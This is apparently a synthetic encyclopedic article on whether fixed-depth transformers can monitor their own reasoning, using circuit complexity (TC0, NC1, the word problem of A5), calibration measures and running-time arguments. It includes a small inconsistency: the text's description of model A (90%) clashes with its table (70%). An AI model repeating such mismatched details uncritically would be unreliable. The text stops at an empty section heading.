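# Computational limits on metacognition in fixed-depth neural networks

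## What metacognition means for a network with a fixed forward pass

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, as when a student doubts a sum and adds it up again. The term comes from psychology, but since about 2023 researchers have also applied it to large language models, because people could rely on a model more safely if it could indicate when its answers were wrong.

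Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a transformer runs its input through a fixed stack of layers. This run, called a forward pass, takes the same number of sequential steps for a hard question as for an easy one. Some researchers conclude from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, that such a network cannot in general check its own reasoning. Others reply that a network can avoid most of this limit by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. Much of the dispute is about what "check its own reasoning" means and what a fixed stack of layers can compute.

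### Monitoring and control

The usual framework comes from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), who studied how people judge and manage their own memory. It splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates that model. Through control, the meta level starts, continues, stops or alters what the object level is doing. Control by itself provides no information about the object level, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control.

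This framework does not require monitoring to be accurate. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own processes, and they study introspective reports for their distortions as well as their valid output. The distortions can be large. In one experiment they describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. People's judgments of how easy something will be to learn, whether they will remember it later, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall also do not correlate highly with one another. Skill at one of these judgments is therefore weak evidence of skill at another.

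The same caution applies to language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition, with many papers using the word for any revision of a model's output. The word is used for at least four abilities. A model may detect an error in its own answer. It may attach a confidence to an answer, such as 80%. It may know what it knows, and so decline a medical question about a disease that does not exist. It may also report an internal state, such as that a researcher has tampered with its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

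Only the last of these requires introspection, which *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines as an accurate report that is causally connected to the internal state and unavailable to outsiders without special access. A model could find mistakes in its own answer the same way it would find them in someone else's.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, treat metacognition in AI as a functional capacity that does not imply conscious awareness. They are stricter than Nelson and Narens, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. By that standard, a signal of doubt that researchers can extract from a network but the network itself never uses would not qualify. It is simpler to keep Nelson and Narens's terms and say that such a network has monitoring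 without control.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be assessed on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Pairing each right answer with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs, and a model with good discrimination gives the right answer higher confidence in most of them.

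| Model | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 of 21 (all ties) |
| B | 99% | 90% | 96.3% | 21 of 21 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 70% | 21 of 21 |

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a model (Model A) that reports 90% confidence on every trial and is right on 90% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B is badly overconfident, since the three answers to which it gave 90% confidence were all wrong. Yet discarding every answer below 95% would remove those three and keep the seven right ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a participant gives 99% confidence to incorrect answers but still separates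 them perfectly from correct ones.

A user with a record of B's past answers can easily correct for its fault by learning how often B is right when it reports 90% confidence. Relabelling the confidence scale does not help with A. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* measures metacognitive efficiency as the information that confidence carries about correctness, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. When seven in ten answers are right, the total uncertainty is about 0.88 bits. A's confidence removes none of it, for a ratio of 0, while B's and C's remove all of it, for a ratio of 1.

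Psychologists have an older measure, meta-d′, which expresses how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same units as d′, the measure of task performance. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means that confidence captures all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that it captures only some of it. Using the ratio avoids crediting a model with self-knowledge merely because it is good at the task.

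Discrimination matters more than calibration in the dispute about fixed depth. A model can be calibrated by learning its average accuracy and giving that figure as its confidence in every answer, without evaluating any of them.

### Inside a forward pass

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) formally describe the steps of a forward pass in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. Each layer then updates the vectors at all positions in two stages.

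The first stage is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query qᵢ from the vector at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the vector at each position j up to and including i. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key, measures how relevant position j is to position i. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward stage then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

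People often suppose that the network keeps nothing between one token and the next except the text. This is a mistake. In ordinary use the software stores the keys and values that every layer has computed for every earlier position, and later positions attend to them. *Latent Introspection* supplies a neat demonstration. The experimenters altered the activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while it processed a fixed first turn of a conversation, and the model could later detect that they had done so. The words of that turn were fixed, so the trace of the alteration must have travelled through the stored activations. (Ordinary sampling of the model's replies can miss the ability.)

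The mistaken belief does have some basis. In the experiments of *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), deleting the stored keys and values and recomputing them from scratch gave identical tokens. Unless someone alters the stored keys and values, the text fully determines them. Storing them saves recomputation, but later positions can use the earlier activations either way.

The architecture restricts the direction in which information can move between layers. A layer at a later position can read what the layer below it produced at earlier positions, but nothing higher. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this wastes higher-level representations of the earlier text, which already exist but are inaccessible to the lower layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*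 (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels. Attention carries information upward, from layer ℓ at one position to layer ℓ+1 at the same or a later one. Information moves down only through the token that the network writes, which enters the next pass at the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token can carry at most about 17 bits.

If a result first appears in layer 30 of a 32-layer network, layers 31 and 32 can use it at the next token position. Layers 1 to 30 must recompute it or run without it, unless the generated token conveys it.

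In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model gave advice suited to a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that he very likely would, and gave no sign of having changed its reading of the word. Mozer and colleagues connect this error with work by Lepori and colleagues on another model, Gemma2-9B. In that model, "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to mean a river bank only in the deep ones, so the shallow layers could not use that meaning when processing the words that followed. Newer models make this particular error much less often. An experiment by Biran and colleagues, cited by Tirosh and colleagues, gives more direct evidence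 that it matters that information flows only from shallow to deep layers. It used questions that require two facts in sequence. When a model had found the first fact in too deep a layer to look up the second, feeding the result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

Information in a forward pass moves from lower layers to upper ones, which suits what Nelson and Narens call monitoring. An upper layer can evaluate what lower layers have computed, and the result can change the output, for example to "I don't know". But the upper layer cannot make the lower layers compute again during the same pass. That kind of control has to wait for the next pass, and the instruction has to fit into a token. A token such as "Wait" can convey the result of the evaluation, but not the more detailed information behind it, which stays in the upper layers.

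### The product of a list of permutations

Theorists study how much a fixed stack of layers can compute by comparing it with a circuit, which is a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, wired together without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, one after another, before it reaches the output. This is also the time the circuit needs if its gates work in parallel.

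Finding the final order of five cards in a row after a list of specified shuffles is a small task that separates the main classes of problem. Each shuffle is one of the 120 permutations of five items. Together, these permutations form the group S₅, where a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Working out the combined effect of a list of them, in order, is called the word problem of the group.

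The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one after another, which takes n steps for n shuffles. The task is therefore in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length.

A quicker method combines neighbouring pairs of shuffles in parallel, so that eight become four, then two, then one. Eight shuffles take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Each combination needs a small circuit of fixed size, so the total depth grows with the logarithm of n. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve at logarithmic depth.

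The class TC0 is more restrictive about depth, which must stay constant however long the list becomes. But its gates can take any number of inputs, and they include a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, which is enough to combine the operations in some groups. For example, if each operation turns a dial with sixty positions by some amount, the order of the turns doesn't matter, so a circuit only has to add up the amounts and take the remainder after dividing by sixty.

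When shuffling cards, the order of the moves matters. If the cards start as A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the opposite order gives C, A, B. With three or four cards, constant-depth circuits can still work out the result of a sequence of shuffles, because the group of shuffles breaks down into pieces in which order does not matter. Groups that break down in this way are called "solvable", and five is the smallest number of cards at which the decomposition fails. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) recounts David Barrington's 1986 proof that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it. A constant-depth circuit for five cards would therefore make NC1 equal to TC0. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody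 has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open.

These limits concern how the required depth grows with the length of the list. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough to combine a million shuffles, so depth alone need not prevent a network of a hundred layers from handling any list it is likely to receive. But if the classes do differ, the theory rules out a single network that handles lists of every length.

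### The sceptical argument and the main reply

The argument that a transformer cannot monitor its own reasoning runs as follows.

1. A single forward pass is shallow: whatever it computes lies in TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 for an idealised transformer.
2. Checking one's own reasoning, in general, requires deeper computation than TC0 allows.
3. Therefore a single forward pass cannot check its own reasoning in general.

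The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the claim about checking. The card task supports that claim. Suppose a model proposes a final order for the cards and has to decide whether it is right. If the shuffle that would undo the proposed result is added to the end of the list, the question becomes whether the longer list returns the cards to their starting order. This is the word problem again, so a pass too shallow to solve the task is also too shallow to check the answer. For other tasks, checking can be easier. Finding the factors of a large number seems to be hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, which a TC0 circuit can do.

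The qualifier "in general" is therefore necessary, though some writers omit it. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026) claims that a feed-forward network has no mechanism for detecting internal inconsistencies, and *Bridging the Gap* (2025) claims that a transformer's fixed pathways "do not evaluate the adequacy of internal representations". Neither claim follows from fixed depth. Layer 20 can compare two results from layer 10 and lower the model's confidence if they disagree. Fixed depth limits how many steps of reasoning the comparison can involve.

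A model may not need to check its answers to have useful confidence. If it has learned that it usually fails on long lists of shuffles, it could lower its confidence as the list grows, which requires only counting. Its confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well across lists of mixed lengths, but no better than model A's among lists of the same length.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that a single pass is enough. In a search, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the search stops when some condition is met, so the number of steps can't be fixed in advance. Looking for a flaw in a long argument is such a search. A single pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it can't keep going until it finds a flaw.

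In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define true introspection much more strictly, as a system's simulation of its own operations, nested to any depth. They conclude that a single forward pass cannot achieve it. That is probably right, but no person is known to achieve it either. Nelson and Narens require only that the meta level have some model of the object level, and their account describes students who misjudge half of what they have studied.

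The main reply to the sceptics is that a single pass is shallow, but a model can run more than one. It can write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, and read it back before answering. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe this as the only way a transformer can add depth. Each token it writes and reads back adds another pass, so T tokens give T passes in sequence. In the card example, the model writes down the order after every shuffle, so no step is harder than a single rearrangement.

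Written steps help with checking as well as solving. When all the steps are written down, a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the one before it, and it can check all the lines in parallel. In principle, a single shallow pass could verify a thousand-line record whose last line it could not have computed on its own.

The reply holds only if the number of steps grows with the problem, so a fixed allowance of three or five is not enough, as Nwadike and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues object that a model rereading its reasoning examines the text, not the process in the weights that produced it. A correct written record is still enough to check whether the cards are in the right order. But it helps explain why the model gave a certain answer only if it reflects what actually happened inside the model, and it may not.

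An architecture may also be able to represent a computation that training never finds. Mozer and colleagues observe that the known construction for tracking changes over n steps with about log n layers shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a network could learn them. For the same reason, a trained model's failure to notice its errors does not prove that the architecture is at fault, since other weights might have done better. An impossibility theorem is stronger because it covers every setting of the weights.

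Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as settling on a meaning for "bank", and regard it as wasteful of computation and memory. Theoretical results about which problems written reasoning can solve don't show how much computation it needs in practice. In one idealised model that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, a transformer that may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. But n³ is a polynomial, and for an input of 10,000 tokens it equals a trillion intermediate tokens.

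## Circuit theory: what one pass can tell about its own answer

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that anything a transformer computes in a single forward pass can also be computed by a family of TC0 circuits, one for each input length. The theorem applies to idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length n. The number of layers is the same for every n, the width of the vectors grows at most polynomially with n, and each number is stored in O(log n) bits.

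The proof replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit and then connects the circuits.

1. A table supplies the starting vector of each token.
2. To get the attention scores, the circuit multiplies queries by keys and adds up the products. TC0 circuits can multiply two numbers, or add up a long list of them, in constant depth. There are about n² scores, but the circuit computes them side by side, which takes more gates and no more depth.
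3. The softmax needs the exponential of each score. A number with O(log n) bits has only polynomially many possible values, so a table of polynomial size can hold all the exponentials. The circuit adds them up and divides, and division is also in TC0.
4. The weighted sum of the values and the feed-forward stage need only more multiplication and addition, plus a step that sets negative numbers to zero.
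5. Each layer becomes a circuit of some fixed depth c, so L layers become a circuit of depth cL.

Neither c nor L depends on n, so the whole pass has constant depth. He and colleagues add that drawing a random token from the final probabilities also takes only constant depth.

The assumption about precision matters because attention can average over the whole input. A network with a constant number of bits per number cannot spread its attention evenly over n positions as n grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such a network falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have constant depth but no majority gates. These circuits cannot even determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Unlimited precision would make the network more powerful than the theorem allows, but most researchers consider it unrealistic. Log precision is the usual assumption in this literature. Real hardware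 uses a fixed number of bits, as in the constant-precision version, but twenty bits are enough to count to a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers are practical to train at enormous scale because many processors can share the work at once, and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any architecture trained at that scale will probably have a similar limit.

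### How a list of shuffles can imitate a circuit

The theorem restricts a pass only on problems outside TC0, and the word problem for shuffles of five cards is probably one of them. The main reason to think so is that Barrington's theorem reduces every problem in NC1 to this one.

Two moves on a row of five cards can work like an AND gate. Move P cycles the first three places, sending the card in place 1 to place 2, the card in 2 to 3 and the card in 3 to 1. Move Q does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. If you do P, do Q, undo P and then undo Q, the cards in places 1 and 4 end up where they started, but the other three have moved in a cycle. If you leave out P and its undoing, Q and its undoing cancel and nothing moves. The same happens if you leave out Q and its undoing, so the row changes only if both moves take place.

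Barrington's proof uses cycles of all five cards, but cycles of three also work. A logical formula becomes a list of shuffles, each depending on one input bit. The list performs a three-card cycle if the formula is true and has no effect if it is false. The list for "A AND B" runs A's list, then B's list, then undoes A's, then undoes B's. The list for "NOT A" is A's list followed by the reverse of its cycle, so the cards move only when A is false. In both cases the resulting cycle again moves three cards, and renumbering the places turns it into whichever cycle the next gate requires.

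Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long. A circuit of depth 10 on 1,024 input bits therefore needs at most 4^10 shuffles, which is about a million, or the square of the number of inputs. In general, a circuit of logarithmic depth needs a list of polynomial length. Each shuffle depends on a single input bit, so a very shallow circuit can write out the list, which completes the reduction.

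The trick fails with four cards. Any two different sets of three places then share two places, and the four moves produce a pair of swaps instead of a cycle. Any two of these double swaps give the same result in either order, so the next AND gate never has any effect.

A three-card cycle is an even permutation because it amounts to an even number of swaps. The 60 even permutations of five items form the group A5, so the construction never needs the other 60 permutations in S5. He and colleagues use A5 as their main test because it allows no partial credit. With S5, a circuit can rule out half the answers by counting the odd permutations in the list, which determines whether the product is even or odd.

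### The ceiling of a task

A shallow circuit that cannot solve a task perfectly might still be right 99% of the time. He and colleagues therefore define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. They write shallowₙ(d, s) for the highest probability of a correct answer, over random inputs of length n, among circuits with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates. The circuits may use random bits. A ceiling of 1/60 means that for every d and s, the best accuracy falls to about 1/60 once n is large enough. The definition fixes d and s in advance because a large enough circuit could store all the answers for any single input length.

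| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Does the ceiling depend on TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a sixty-position dial | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | No |
| Even shuffles of four cards, together with turns of a five-position dial | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | No |
| All shuffles of five cards (S5) | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | Yes |
| Even shuffles of five cards (A5) | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | Yes |
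| Whether the number of 1s is odd, at constant precision | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |

The ceilings for the card tasks assume that every shuffle in the list is random. Other lists can be much easier. If nearly all lists contain at most three shuffles that move any cards, a shallow circuit can find those shuffles by counting and then combine them, so the ceiling rises almost to 1. The circuit would still fail on some lists in A5, but those lists would be rare.

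For random lists in A5, the ceiling is as low as it can be. This follows from a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, and He and colleagues give a version of its proof. The proof disguises a hard list g₁, …, gₙ as a random one by replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h₀, …, hₙ are random elements of A5. When the new list is multiplied out, every h except h₀ and hₙ cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ. The new list is completely random, but anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can easily recover the original product from this one.

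Suppose a shallow circuit were slightly better than guessing on random lists. We could then run it in parallel on many disguised copies of the same hard list. Its errors would follow a statistical pattern that does not depend on the list, so we could find the right product by comparing the results with a stored table of that pattern. Even an accuracy of 1/60 + 1/nᵏ, for some fixed k, would therefore be enough to build a shallow circuit that is right on every list, and NC1 would equal TC0.

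The ceiling holds however the network was trained. It also applies to any procedure that runs the network a fixed number of times, because when one pass reads the output of another, their depths add, and the sum of a fixed number of constants is a constant. Asking the network to review its answer three more times, with a one-token reply each time, therefore cannot get it past the ceiling.

### From solving to monitoring

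A limit on monitoring follows from a short argument. For a task with yes-or-no answers, let f(x) be the answer one pass gives to input x. A monitor m, which is another pass or the last few layers of the same one, takes x and f(x) as input and outputs "right" or "wrong". We can then define a new solver g that keeps f(x) when m outputs "right" and reverses it when m outputs "wrong".

If m judges the answer correctly, g is correct, because it either keeps a right answer or reverses a wrong one. Otherwise g is wrong, so g and m have the same accuracy. Since g needs only two passes and one more gate, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, and neither can m's.

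In a yes-or-no version of the card task, half of the lists of shuffles return the cards to their starting order, and the other half leave them in a different order that is fixed in advance. Miles and Viola's theorem implies that a shallow circuit cannot distinguish the two kinds of list, so a one-pass monitor does no better than a coin toss when the lists are long. The same result holds for a network with constant precision that must decide whether its input has an odd number of 1s, and the proof in that case needs no unproved assumption.

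The bound allows some useful monitoring when the ceiling is above one half, and it rules out telling right answers from wrong ones entirely only if the ceiling is no higher than guessing. Suppose that the ceiling is 90% and that the network reaches it, with 100 wrong answers in every 1,000. A monitor that always outputs "right" is correct 90% of the time, and no one-pass monitor can be correct more often. But a monitor could flag 50 of the wrong answers if it also flagged at least 50 right ones. (Otherwise, reversing all the flagged answers would lift the network's accuracy above the ceiling.) With 50 of each flagged, 94.4% of the remaining 900 answers would be correct, which may be a worthwhile improvement.

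A poorly trained network may also fall well short of the ceiling. A better monitor could then catch many of its errors, because a better solver of the same depth exists.

### Sixty possible answers

When a task has sixty possible answers, rejecting one does not reveal which of the others is right. Accuracy also becomes a poor measure of a monitor's quality. On long lists in A5, a monitor that rejects every answer is correct 59 times out of 60, far above the ceiling of the task, but it provides no information about any particular answer.

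A better measure uses two rates, the share a of right answers that the monitor approves and the share b of wrong answers that it approves. A useful monitor has a high a and a low b. Suppose the network is right on 1/60 of the lists, and a new solver keeps every approved answer and replaces each rejected one with a random choice from the other 59 elements.

- Right answers make up 1/60 of the total. The solver keeps a share a of them, which contributes a/60 to its accuracy.
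- Wrong answers make up 59/60 of the total. The monitor rejects a share 1 − b of them, and each replacement has a 1/59 chance of being right. This contributes (59/60) × (1 − b) × (1/59), or (1 − b)/60.

The new solver's accuracy is therefore (1 + a − b)/60. The solver still uses only a fixed number of passes, so for any fixed k, its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60 + 1/nᵏ once the lists are long enough. This means a − b is at most 60/nᵏ, which approaches zero as n grows. Swapping "approve" and "reject" gives the same bound on b − a, so on long lists the monitor approves right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

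A perfect monitor would have a = 1 and b = 0, and the new solver would be right on 2/60 of the lists, or 3.3%. The gain is small, but the ceiling rules out any accuracy noticeably above 1.7%. The gain would be much larger if the monitor could judge any proposed answer, not just the network's own. A circuit could then check all sixty elements in parallel and output the one the monitor approved. In discussing models that grade reasoning, He and colleagues make the general point that a shallow verifier of a conclusion given without its reasoning would also be a shallow solver.

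The bound also applies when the output is a confidence instead of a verdict, because any cut-off, such as 50%, turns the confidence into a rule for approving or rejecting answers. Since the bound holds at every cut-off, the confidence must have almost the same distribution on right answers as on wrong ones.

The network can still be perfectly calibrated, as model A was, by reporting a confidence of 1/60 in every answer, but its metacognitive efficiency would then be zero.

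### Growing depth, long inputs and easy checks

The limit is asymptotic, so it does not specify a length at which a particular model must fail. If the depth can grow with log n, the limit on A5 no longer applies. A network that gained enough layers for one more round of pairing each time the list doubled could compute the product, compare it with the proposed answer and so monitor perfectly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers whose depth grows this way.

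This concession matters a lot because twenty rounds are enough for a million shuffles. Logarithmic depth doesn't help with everything. For example, nobody knows a much better way to evaluate an arbitrary circuit than working through its layers in order, and a circuit can have many more layers than the logarithm of its size. But it is hard to argue from the card task alone that a large fixed-depth model could not check the answers it gives in practice.

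The limit also concerns random lists of one length, whereas people ask models a mixture of easy and hard questions. On such a mixture, a monitor can separate right answers from wrong ones very well using only the length of the input, without evaluating any answer. Suppose that half the lists are short enough for the network to solve every time, and the other half are so long that it solves only one in sixty. The network is then right on 50.8% of all the lists. A monitor that approves every answer to a short list and rejects every answer to a long one approves 98.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

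Besides length, a monitor could use the number of shuffles that move any cards, and lower its confidence when there are many. To find out whether a network can evaluate its own answers, an experimenter would have to compare questions that match on every such clue. That is easy enough with lists of shuffles but hard with ordinary questions, where topic, phrasing and length may all indicate difficulty. But for a user who only wants to know when to trust a model, it may not matter how the monitor tells right answers from wrong ones.

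The limit doesn't apply to some tasks because, as with factoring, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs of users, and a shallow circuit can look them all up at once. Similarly, satisfiability, the task of finding values for the variables of a logical formula that make it true, seems to be very hard, but substituting proposed values into the formula is easy. A one-pass monitor could judge such proposals perfectly even if the network that made them hardly ever succeeded.

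This is consistent with the result for A5, where an easy check would have led to an easy solution because a circuit can test all sixty elements in parallel. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to test.

The form of the answer also matters. If the network outputs only "yes" or "no" when asked whether 300 mutual friends exist, the argument about reversing rejected answers applies, and the ceiling limits the monitor again. A network that answers "yes" can supply the group as evidence, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would always be available for "no". One-pass monitoring is therefore most promising when a model must produce something inspectable, such as a schedule that meets a set of constraints or a written derivation, and much less so when it gives only a verdict.

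### Which assumptions still hold

For networks with log precision, the limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which was still listed as open in September 2026. Researchers have proved only much weaker results about threshold circuits, whose gates take weighted votes. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), they have shown that certain functions need more than a linear number of gates, but only in circuits of depth two, or of depth three with restrictions on the weights. The bound for depth three is roughly n¹·⁵. For larger constant depths, they can show that some functions need slightly more than a linear number of wires. To separate the two classes, they would need to find a problem in NC1 that requires more than any polynomial number of gates at every constant depth.

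This could change quickly, since AI systems settled several long-standing problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture for circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't imply the corresponding statement for ordinary Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described further lower bounds from the same week, on multiplying matrices and computing the Fourier transform, and wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, did not expect to see one in his lifetime.

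None of these results separates TC0 from NC1. A proof of P ≠ NP would not necessarily separate them either, because both classes lie inside P. The limit on monitoring in A5 would no longer depend on a conjecture if someone proved that the classes differ. If they are equal, the limit disappears, although the circuits that solve the task might be too large to be useful.

Two other popular assumptions have already failed. The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three terms, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. A stronger form was that as the clauses get longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the exponential time hypothesis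 is false. The strong form is therefore false too, because it implies the ordinary one. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, for any fixed clause length, as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes both hypotheses. But the improvement comes very slowly. With a million variables, log log n/√log n is still about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant). Satisfiability remains a good example of a task where finding an answer is much harder than checking one.

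The refutation does not affect the limit for A5, which is about depth and not running time. It does affect proofs that assume the strong hypothesis to show that attention cannot be computed much faster than by comparing every query with every key. Computational Complexity lists a closely related bound among those affected. The strong hypothesis implied that no algorithm could decide in substantially fewer than n² steps whether any two of n vectors are at right angles. As Fortnow points out, such bounds may still be true, but they now need another proof.

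## Running-time and self-reference arguments against self-checking

A forward pass performs a fixed number of sequential steps and, for an input of a given length, a fixed amount of arithmetic. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues from this that language models cannot check difficult work. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a pass takes about N²·d operations, because attention compares every token with every other. The content of the input does not change the count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on the paper's test system for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the user wanted an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

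Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns prompts of length N that contain a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N. They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" on such a prompt. Hallucinating usually means producing a plausible falsehood, but they also count correct answers that a model reaches by accident, without carrying out the task.

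The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. They showed that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². A pass limited to N²·d steps must therefore fail on some problems. Likewise, if one agent's task requires more steps than a pass can take, another agent with the same limit cannot in general verify the work.

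This reasoning is sound for some tasks, and it does not depend on an unproved conjecture, as the limit on depth does. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a good example, Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use only addition and order. Any program that decides whether such statements are provable needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c above zero. Since the answers are yes or no, checking an answer is as hard as finding it, as in the yes-or-no version of the card task.

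But the theorem is too broad as stated, because O(n³) is an upper limit on the steps a task takes. Adding up n numbers takes about n steps, so it too has complexity O(n³). Showing that a task is beyond a single pass requires a lower limit on its steps, which two of the three main examples in *Hallucination Stations* lack.

### Matrices, lists and routes

One of these examples is multiplying two n×n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the method taught in schools. Faster methods have existed since the late 1960s. Aaronson reports that OpenAI published a method on 6 October 2026 whose number of operations grows as about n^2.25, and a proof on 24 November that no method can have a lower exponent.

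Even the school method of multiplying matrices takes fewer operations than a forward pass performs. Two n×n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that writes them out has at least 2n² tokens, and the pass performs at least 4n⁴·d operations. For n = 100, that is 400 million times d, while the school method needs one million multiplications. The fixed depth is also sufficient, since each entry of the result is a sum of products, which a TC0 circuit can compute.

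Checking a matrix product is easier than computing it. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for testing whether AB = C. It chooses a random vector x of 0s and 1s, computes Bx and then A(Bx), and compares the result with Cx. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² steps. If C is wrong, at least half of these vectors expose the error, so twenty random vectors miss it at most about once in a million. With n = 1,000, the twenty tests take 60 million steps, while the school method of multiplying takes a billion. OpenAI's lower bound means that for large matrices no future method of multiplying can be as fast as this check.

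Another example is listing all nᵏ strings of k tokens from a vocabulary of n. This task has a minimum running time because the answer is so long, but each pass only has to produce the next token. With two tokens and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings, and continuing it is as easy as counting in binary. With k = 100, it has about 10³⁰ strings, too many for any computer to print.

Sikka and Sikka use the travelling salesperson problem as their example of checking. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, a checker that used no shortcuts would have to compare it with all 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp showed how to find the best route through n cities in about n²·2ⁿ steps, by building it up from the best routes through smaller sets of cities. For 20 cities that is 420 million steps, less than 0.5% of the operations that Llama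 performs on a 17-token prompt, though the network's design fixes what those operations are. The work still grows exponentially, so it becomes unmanageable for larger n.

### Agents and reasoning models

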